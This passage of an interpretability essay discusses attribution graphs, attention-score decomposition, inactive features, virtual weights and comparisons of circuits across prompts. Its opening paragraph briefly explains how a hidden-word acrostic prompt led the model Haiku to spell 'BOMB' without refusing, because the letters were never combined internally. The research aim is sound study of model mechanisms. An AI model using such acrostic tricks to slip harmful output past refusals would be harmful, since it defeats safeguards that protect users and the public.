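Haiku, a different model, also extracted the initial of each word to write "BOMB" in response to the hidden-word prompt, using features that promote particular letters in particular places. At a coarse grain, this is the same mechanism as in the "DAG" case, but the details differ. In 18L, the "say DA" features combined information from two of the words. In Haiku's graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that the letters were never combined internally, and that each one separately made "BOMB" more likely. They suggest that this is why Haiku did not recognize the dangerous word before writing it. The difference might not matter for explaining how models build acronyms,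 but it is needed to explain why Haiku failed to refuse.

Williams and colleagues criticize the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They argue that different decompositions can serve different aims, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. This supports choosing the grain to suit the question, but not every grouping is informative. If a researcher defines a group as whatever features promote "during", the group is certain to recur whenever the model writes "during". The recurrence is a discovery only if the group's members have something else in common, such as similar inputs or similar responses to intervention.

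The level of detail in a trace can also hide how general a mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues look for features and connections that recur across prompts, but they describe the amount of generalization they find this way as a lower bound. Two features with different labels may contribute to the same mechanism, and comparing lists of features would miss this.

### Why the model copied "Sally"

A trace can be incomplete even as an explanation of its own prompt. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". With attention fixed, the graph has strong edges from features at the first "Sally" to features that promote the same name at the end. It shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".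 They call this case something of a regression because researchers had already explained such copying in very small models, where an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next.

Kamath and colleagues tried to fill the gap by breaking down the attention scores. A head's score depends on the residual stream vectors at two positions, with the matrix Ω between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

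score(d, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ Ω uⱼ)

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and vector of feature i at position d, the position that gathers the information, and bⱼ and uⱼ are those of feature j at position s. (The full sum also has terms for constants and reconstruction errors.) Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 50 active features at each position there would be 2,500 pairs, so the method ranks the terms by size. It also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so a researcher can see which heads to examine.

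For the aunt prompt, the method found two stages. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the preceding "Aunt", because features for first names there pair with features for titles that come before names. These heads carry over the information that Sally is the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

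To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores and only for selected heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they also kept the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so. If they are right, a head can help produce the output without making a difference to it, like a soldier in Glennan's firing squad.

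The banana prompts show how much a graph with fixed attention can leave out. Features at "banana" activated a feature for plausible properties in the yellow case and one for discordant statements in the red case. The input features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers. Different heads carried the information in each case, and their attention scores depended on how well the colour matched the fruit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the score calculation changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No", although the prompt still contained "yellow".

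So the later method does explain something that the original graphs could only take for granted, but several gaps remain. One is that attention is a competition between positions. Suppose that "Sally" has a score of 3 and its only rival has a score of 1. The share of attention that goes to "Sally" is

e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88

If a third position also has a score of 3, the share drops to about 0.47, even though nothing about "Sally" has changed. A full explanation has to include why other positions scored low. The method provides the numbers, but researchers still have to search them by hand for the effects that mattered.

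Kamath and colleagues also set aside the influence of word order, which would presumably matter if the text mentioned two aunts. The simple account has one important pair of features, but many unrelated pairs actually contribute to the same score. In a variant about an Aunt Mary Sue, the score depended both on "Mary" features matching features for the word after "Mary" and on features for aunts' names matching each other. They write that even this is a dramatic oversimplification.

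Sometimes the method explains an output with features whose own activity it can't fully explain. When Haiku is asked to choose among three dates for the end of the Second World War, it picks option B, 1945. The heads attend to option B because "correct answer" features are active there, and moving those features to another option can change the response. The graph suggests that information about the end of the war came from the question, but error terms hide the details of how it made those features active at 1945.

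To find out which attention heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which are sparse coding models that reconstruct a vector instead of predicting an MLP block's output. As a result, the effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear. They warn that the edges for these effects may be highly specific to the prompt, so explaining attention may have made other edges less likely to be invariant.

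### Inactive features

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which contribute nothing to any edge. But a feature's inactivity may still make a difference to the output. In Glennan's example, a driver who failed to brake made a difference to the collision in this way, without producing it.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Haiku apologized that it could find no record of him. In the graph, some features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features get input from others that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they appear to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

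When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". The researchers found that features for known people and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weaker or completely inactive. A standard graph for "Basketball" includes only active features, so it would show why the model named that sport but not what had kept it from apologizing. Ameisen and colleagues could add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspected that it mattered, but finding it among tens of millions was difficult. To do so, they compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and concentrated on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

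Interventions largely supported the account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Haiku refuse, and most interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

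An explanation of one answer needs a second prompt because countless features were inactive when Haiku wrote "Basketball", just as countless things failed to happen before the driver's collision. Most of these absences are irrelevant, and the comparison with Batkin picks out a relevant one. The comparison also specifies what is being explained, because "why basketball?", like Hitchcock's question about Watson's push, is incomplete until we say what the alternative was. Comparing Jordan with Batkin explains why Haiku answered instead of apologizing. To explain why it named basketball and not football, one would compare Jordan with a footballer.

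The claim is still singular rather than general, because it is about what happened when Haiku answered the question about Jordan. The Batkin prompt only helped researchers find it. In principle, they might not need a second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest suppressing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones then become active. This would show which features were close to becoming active on the original prompt, but it would take many more runs.

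Researchers can reuse a feature found in this way. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less well-known author, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the "known answer" and "known person" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active in the Karpathy case. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku probably recognized Karpathy's name, and this recognition suppressed the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. This is a token mechanism for a single error, but the researchers would have had trouble finding it without the earlier comparison.

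### Whether an explanation has to compress

A more basic objection to explaining single outputs is that a trace of one output does not seem to compress anything. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, as the equation for a pendulum replaces a long table of its positions. A pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, whereas 16 bits are enough to specify one text token from a vocabulary of 50,000. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that we want to explain how a neural network generalizes, meaning how it uses structure in its training data to deal with new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise defines the field as the study of the mechanisms underlying generalization.

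Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal measures make the objection sharper. One of the virtues on their list is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

where E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. With a single observation, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. An explanation of one output therefore cannot have this virtue at all. It may also do badly on fruitfulness, which they define as the probability it gives to observations that were not available when somebody proposed it.

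A singularist can reply that these are virtues of a theory about many events, and that someone who asks why Barthes died is not asking for such a theory. The companion paper gives this reply some support. In it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be about the model, refer to real entities within it, make testable predictions, and follow a continuous causal chain. They contrast such causal chains with explanations that appeal to general laws, and they do not mention multiple prompts in any of the four requirements. In *Evaluating Explanations*, an appeal to general principles counts in an explanation's favour but is not a condition for being an explanation.

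A trace also has to account for more than the final text token. Researchers who test a graph observe what happens when they suppress "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group", and the graph is supposed to account for all of these results. A single prompt then yields several observations, so co-explanation no longer has to be zero. The graph also summarizes an enormous number of intermediate values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's length relative to a background theory. If that theory includes the features, which researchers learn once from a large body of text and then use for every prompt, the explanation of a single run can be quite short.

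The reply succeeds for explanations of single events. It does not help if the "DAG" graph is offered as an account of how 18L completes acronyms, because that claim covers many prompts and has to compress what happens on them. Even the singularist relies on regularities in the individual links. Glennan can explain the accident without a law about literary critics because he has generalizations about what moving vehicles do to people. If a graph's edges held only at the activations the researchers recorded, the graph would only record that run. It would lack both the regularities that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require and the change-relating generalizations that Glennan requires.

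## From one prompt to the weights shared by all prompts

An attribution graph might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated some later feature. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) raises the question of whether a feature for English surnames would activate the same later feature on another input. The graph can't show this because it omits the English feature, which was inactive on that prompt. A researcher could trace more prompts or look at the trained weights, which are the same for every prompt. If the weights connect both surname features to the later one in the same way, the Polish case is an instance of a more general mechanism.

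### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two features is the direct connection strength that the trained weights imply. For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, it is

V(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_sℓ · e_t)

where e_t is the target's encoder vector and d_sℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ. The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the residual stream. If there are two such layers, and the source's decoder vectors for them have inner products of 0.1 and 0.2 with the target's encoder vector, the virtual weight is 0.3.

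In the earlier example of an edge that differed between two prompts, this 0.3 was the part of the edge that ran along the residual stream, and it was the same for both prompts. The part that went through an attention head changed with the head's attention, so a virtual weight covers only the direct paths along the residual stream.

These virtual weights leave out all movement of information between positions, so they cannot explain how "Digital" affected features at the end of the acronym prompt. They can describe the connection from "say DA" to "say DAG", since both are active at the same position. Researchers could calculate a separate weight for every attention head that might connect two features, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would be useful only if researchers understood what determines where each head attends, and that it would still omit paths through several heads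 in sequence.

Where a virtual weight does apply, it lets us infer from one prompt to others. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call the constancy of these connections "edge invariance". They argue that if one feature was a main contributor to another on one prompt, we can largely expect the second to be active again whenever the first is, unless new features counteract it. This is a change-relating generalization, with the absence of such counteracting features as a background condition.

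### Connections that do no work

A virtual weight exists for every pair of features in different layers, including unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games. Some made sense, such as those connecting it to another game-name feature and to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

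They attribute this to interference. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third vector has to overlap with at least one of them. The residual stream has many more dimensions, but millions of features read from it and write to it, so their vectors must overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the weights between features then overlap as well, so a list of virtual weights contains connections that the model didn't need to learn. An attribution graph avoids most of these connections because it includes only features that are active on the prompt. Olah and colleagues write that this was the main reason for studying single prompts.

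Ameisen and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by checking the connections of 1,000 features that are active on addition prompts against about 150 million text tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in this sample. They treat this as suggestive, because a larger sample might contain texts in which some of those connections are used.

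*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports a clearer case in a one-layer transformer. The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output along the residual stream favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse, but other paths outweigh it. The weight runs from an input text token to an output and involves no transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't explain it.

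Like the claim about eating uranium-235, a virtual weight between two features that never occur together may correctly describe what would happen if the source feature became active. But the connection has never operated, so it is not part of a type mechanism. To find type mechanisms in the weights, researchers have to know which connections the model uses.

### Weighting by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to filter out interference. One is to restrict the analysis to features that are active on a narrow set of prompts. The other is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together, averaged over a large sample of text. The simpler version of this measure gives the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

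ERA(s→t) = E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s] × V(s→t)

where E is the average over the sample, a_s and a_t are the activations of source and target, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is the average contribution of the source to the target along the residual stream, counting only the places where the target is active.

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main concept. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more importance to places where the target is strongly active:

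TWERA(s→t) = (E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]) × V(s→t)

A made-up example shows how these corrections can reverse a ranking. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 text tokens, and the target, a game-name feature, is active on ten of them, eight times at 3.0 and twice at 0.5. A chess feature is active at 4.0 on each of the eight tokens where the target is at 3.0. A tax-law feature has a much larger virtual weight, but it is active on only one of the target's ten tokens, where it is at 4.0 and the target is at 0.5. A third feature is active at 20 on all English text.

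| Source feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 0.90 | 0.0036 | 0.072 |
| Chess | 0.20 | 0.0064 | 0.768 |
| English text | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 1.000 |

The tax-law feature's virtual weight is 4.5 times the chess feature's, but its TWERA is less than a tenth of the chess feature's. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the real game-name feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable, and the game-name and frisbee features stayed on the list.

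The third row shows a weakness. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights have a high TWERA, so the correction does more than remove interference. In the example, the English-text feature adds 1.0 to the target's input every time. But it adds the same amount on all other English text, so it can't explain why the model was about to name a game.

Both measures also handle inhibition badly. Suppose a cooking feature has a virtual weight of −2 and always keeps the game-name feature inactive. The two are then never active together, so both scores are zero, as they would be for a connection that does nothing. The better a feature is at suppressing another, the more likely the correction is to discard the connection. Inactive features cause a similar problem on a single prompt.

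Turner and colleagues found inhibition of this kind in their small model. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. Its most useful connections include strong negative weights from other whitespace text tokens, so it needs more input from attention to become active. The researchers could detect such effects because they calculated what the feature's activation would have been without each connection, instead of counting only the places where it was active.

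### Adding 36 and 59

The most detailed result from virtual weights concerns addition, and it began with a single traced prompt. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers "95". In the graph, features for the two numbers represent their last digits and their sizes, some exactly and some roughly. The computation then splits into parallel paths. On the ones-digit path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a lookup-table feature for adding numbers that end in those digits, which in turn activates features for sums ending in 5. The magnitude paths use approximate values to estimate that the sum is near 92. Together, the paths produce 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

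Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activations of each group of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the rest of the ones-digit path but left most of the magnitude path intact. Haiku then answered 98, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck, because reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the magnitude path and left the ones-digit path intact.

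There is also a reason to expect lookup-table features in other sums. A feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions, so if the two numbers arrive separately, the input has the form f(a) + g(b). Imagine a feature that detects a sum of 5 in one step. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between receiving the numbers and representing their sum, which lookup-table features provide. This argument depends on how features work, not on any particular prompt, but it doesn't determine which intermediate features the model learned.

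### From one sum to ten thousand

Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. For each feature active at the equals sign, they drew a 100-by-100 grid showing its activation on every sum. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to final digits appears as a regular lattice. The grid completely describes what the feature responds to on these prompts.

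They then kept only features that were active on at least ten of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. For 18L, this left 2,931 features out of 10 million, or at most about 4.3 million pairs instead of some 50 trillion. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the two features' grids. Features for one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for properties of the sum. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 and the one for 7 and 8.

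The generalization is about how the features are organized. The lookup-table feature in the graph for 36 + 59 matters only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 sums. Graphs for the other 98% would need different lookup-table features in the same place between the inputs and the sum. The sums 36 + 59 and 27 + 48 therefore have different mechanisms at the level of individual features, but those mechanisms are instances of one type at a coarser level.

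Ameisen and colleagues describe this type mechanism as a graph of heuristics that build on one another. It differs from the method people learn at school, and almost none of its features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. The researchers found similar families of features in Haiku and 18L, but those in 18L were less precise, which may be why 18L got 98.6% of the sums right while Haiku got all of them.

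The result depended on a domain small enough to list in full. Ameisen and colleagues could see what each feature responds to across the whole domain instead of guessing from a few examples, and they could exclude features unrelated to addition before looking at the weights. When they first labelled the features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For example, they took the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next when it was active.

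Haiku also uses these features on inputs outside the grid. The same lookup-table feature is active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must predict the year of volume 36. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A study limited to prompts with plus signs would have missed this use, so the 10,000 sums show how the features work together but not when the model adds.

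Other models reuse addition as well. The interpretability company Goodfire found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. In that account, the numbers are represented by circular patterns in the activations rather than by lookup-table features. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, similarly found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. Ameisen and colleagues regard that work as complementary to their own, and think some of the less important features they found may be by-products of such periodic patterns. If so, a description in terms of features may be general but not the simplest one available.

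### Why ordinary text is harder

For most other behaviours, Ameisen and colleagues found the connections between features hard to understand across prompts, which they blame on interference and the missing attention paths. Features are also often too specific, which adds to the difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues had some success with refusals, where features for particular kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests in general.

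For example, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so no single virtual weight can represent the connection between a context that calls for "during" and the word. The connection is spread over many pairs of features, each relevant to some of the prompts.

Addition is split up in the same way, with separate features for different pairs of digits, but the grids show which of these features belong together. Nobody has a comparable list of every context in which "during" is the right word. Researchers can group the features by hand, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalizes, because different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

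### Later attempts to read whole networks

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) applied the approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together, and used the results to build a circuit for each of 50 kinds of object. To test the circuits, they fixed the ten most important features in each at their average values and measured how often the model still recognized the object. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. It fell only to 0.48 when they chose the features by virtual weight alone, and to 0.50 when they chose them by co-activation alone.

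This is good evidence that the two kinds of information are worth combining. The advantage was smaller for another model, DINO, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.62 with the combined measure and to 0.67 with virtual weights alone. Disabling randomly chosen features also changed the results somewhat, and raised CLIP's accuracy to 0.66, so small differences may not mean much. The test also evaluates only features, not the connections between them. A feature can be essential for recognizing a school bus even if the circuit misrepresents what that feature affects.

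To measure the connections themselves, Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer, 2.9-million-parameter model as about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's output probabilities, and for a sample of weights they also measured whether removing the weight makes the predictions better or worse. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone is a poor guide to usefulness. But the weights with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly useful.

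Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01, from 3.38. But about 100 million weights remain, many times more than the original model has. Nearly half of the sampled weights were useful on average, if only slightly, which suggests that a better filter wouldn't help much. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, and think that progress will require a better set of parts than tokens and transcoder features. Other researchers train models to have few connections from the start. Turner and colleagues cite a replication of that work in which the circuits were small and interpretable but could misrepresent the model's computation.

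### What the corrected weights describe

A virtual weight is the same for every input, but a co-activation measure is an average over a collection of texts, so it depends on which texts are chosen. If the sample in the earlier example had consisted of articles about gambling taxes, the tax-law feature might have come first. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes this criticism of TWERA, whose values can differ so much from the original weights that it has limited reliability as a weight-based method. Chen and colleagues' circuits also depend on the choice of texts, although their paper describes them as input-invariant.

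Any type mechanism has some dependence of this kind. Krickel's account relies on how often one type of mechanism produces a phenomenon, which depends on the cases included. The virtual weight gives the effect the source would have on the target if it were active, while co-activation measures how often the two are active together. A claim about how a model generally does something needs both, and should include which texts were used to measure co-activation.

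The dependence matters most to developers who worry about inputs nobody has tried. A connection that scores zero in the sample may still operate on an unusual prompt. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

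Virtual weights between transcoder features also directly describe only the replacement model, and weights meant to cover all prompts include no error terms to correct for the transcoder's mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output on its training texts might have learned a different function, and would then give wrong outputs on other inputs. To extend a claim from these weights to the original model, researchers have to intervene in the original model on inputs from across the range the claim covers. The interventions on 36 + 59 support the ones-digit and magnitude paths for that sum. For most of the other 9,999 sums, the evidence is the pattern of activations and the transcoder's weights.

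## When different prompts give different circuits

Another way to get from one traced prompt to a type mechanism is to trace many prompts and compare their circuits. If a mechanism recurs, the circuits for prompts of the same kind should resemble one another. The comparison is difficult because researchers rarely publish a representative sample of their graphs, and because two circuits can differ even when the model does the same thing on both prompts.

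### Which graphs researchers publish

Patel and colleagues used their automatic annotation system to search for interesting graphs. They collected 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, avoiding those where the next word was very common or easy to predict, and had a language model rate the annotated graph for each. They reviewed ten graphs by hand and presented two. In one, Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers are active, although the text doesn't mention water. After "Fork", the model writes "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

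This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it doesn't show how common such planning is. The ratings favoured surprising graphs, and the researchers did not review the other 990. Lindsey and colleagues' case studies on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread were selected in a similar way, from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave a satisfying graph. If graphs are easier to read when the mechanism is simple, the published ones will make models look simpler than they are.

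To estimate how common a mechanism is, researchers have to choose the prompts before they see the graphs. Patel and colleagues did this in their test on capital cities, which used 50 questions about US states and 50 about countries. Their system found features for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs, and a manual check found them in two of the remaining three, bringing the total to 99. The result covers only one model and one kind of question, but unlike a collection of case studies, it gives the proportion of prompts for which the step appeared.

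### Tracing the causes of attention

Franco and colleagues made it practical to compare large numbers of prompts with a method called ACC++. For each attention head that draws on some position, ACC++ finds what made the head attend there. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the head's matrix Ω as a sum of simple pieces, so that its attention score becomes

score(d, s) = Σₖ σₖ (x_dᵀ uₖ)(vₖᵀ x_s)

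where each σₖ is a number and uₖ and vₖ are directions. A term contributes a lot to the score when x_d extends far along uₖ and x_s extends far along vₖ. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the amount of uₖ at position d is the total of what the earlier components wrote in that direction. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution along one direction a signal.

ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it estimates how much each signal adds to the head's attention. It then removes signals, starting with the most important, and recalculates the attention each time until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the causes. If some of them came from other attention heads, the method explains those heads' attention in the same way, until no attention is left to explain.

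The method needs only a single run of the model. It doesn't use a transcoder, so its circuits contain no reconstruction errors, and it explains the attention patterns that attribution graphs usually hold fixed. But it doesn't trace what made an MLP block send a signal, and its threshold is based on a rule of thumb.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the IOI task, in which the model has to name the person mentioned only once. They label the order of names in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" ABBA, because the names are Mary, John, John and the answer is Mary. Swapping the first two names gives the order BABA. They combined both orders with 15 wordings, which differed in details such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then", and traced every prompt on which the model gave the right name.

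To compare two circuits, they listed each circuit's edges along with the direction that each signal used, and calculated the Jaccard distance between the lists:

distance(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, two circuits that have 150 entries each and share 100 of them have 200 distinct entries in total, so their distance is 0.5. Two edges between the same components count as different if the signal travels along a different direction in each. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits that were closest to one another.

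In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order of names, and the wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size that also gives the right answers, the circuits formed more, smaller clusters that followed the wording. A researcher who had traced only one order of names in GPT-2 small would have found very consistent circuits and could easily have concluded that they described the whole task.

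### The same head with different signals

Franco and colleagues then picked a representative circuit from each GPT-2 cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster, and compared the signals that each head received. Many signals were similar in both circuits. The main exception was head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer to the output. The signals it received in the two circuits were on the same text token but pointed in partly opposite directions.

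In the BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at "to". Head 9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because their signals match, and copies the name. In ABBA sentences, the answer is the first name, so this signal would point to the wrong one. Head 9 instead relies on more general cues about sentence structure, such as whether a word repeats or mirrors an earlier one.

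If this is right, a researcher who listed only the components would miss a real difference in how the model finds the name. But a language model wrote the descriptions from texts where each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues consider them only suggestive. The descriptions did statistically better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison of head 9 is also based on one representative circuit per cluster. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, though, and random variation would be unlikely to divide the prompts so neatly by name order.

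They found a similar pattern across languages when they traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits shared many components and clustered first by name order, then by language within each name order, so some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 for a measure of syntactic distance and 0.88 for a measure of common ancestry. But four languages give only six pairs, so these correlations could easily change with a larger sample.

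### Seventy-five circuits for one task

One might conclude from clusters like these that a model has a separate mechanism for each kind of prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. A model read five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and was supposed to continue with the sixth.

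They drew the words from four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control condition with a natural mix of frequencies. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automatic method that starts with the whole network and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with what the edge would carry if random words replaced the repeated ones. If the output barely changes, it deletes the edge. ACDC finds one circuit for a whole set of prompts, here about a thousand, whereas ACC++ finds one for each prompt. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters in each of the five conditions, three times with fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

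Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for two from different bands, where 1 would mean that the circuits were identical. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency therefore changed most of the edges. The circuits still looked specialized because, in every model, two from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands, and in the four larger models, rare words gave larger circuits.

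Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected performance. They added the edges specific to one band to the edges that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The gain on other bands, as a share of the gain on the original band, ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest.

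By themselves, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But a broader core of edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If two routes through the network carry the same information, deleting just one changes little, so ACDC deletes one and then has to keep the other. Small differences between the prompts can decide which route ACDC keeps, so the resulting circuits can look different even though the network uses both routes each time.

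They call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but not correspondingly in what they do. They also tested this without the circuits, using interchange interventions. They took the residual stream vector at the last position of one prompt, put it into a run on another prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. At the layer where this worked best, it succeeded at least 94% of the time in all models above 70 million parameters, with little difference between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands. So the model represents common and rare answers the same way at that layer. The test is less informative about how the model found those answers, because the best layers were mostly near the end, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, where the answer may already have been settled.

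Transfer between bands was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Their main tests on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation. Rare words did not consistently give larger circuits there, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. The shared core again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Frequency had one clear effect on the copying task, where the models settled on rare words in later layers than common ones, though Makou and colleagues don't know why.

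### A control with two real rules

A negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first text token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training.

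Seven models learned both rules. The researchers disabled groups of components to check that the rules depended on different parts of the network. In six models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but left the memorized answers intact, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers had the opposite effect. When the researchers ran their usual tests on these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

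So the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they use different components. In this control, however, the two rules also require different answers. A model trained to give the same answer in two different ways, using the same components for both, would have been closer to the case of head 9. Makou and colleagues did not test such a model. They also defined circuits by the connections between whole components and did not examine the features inside them. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so if common and rare words used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would still transfer.

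### Why the two results are compatible

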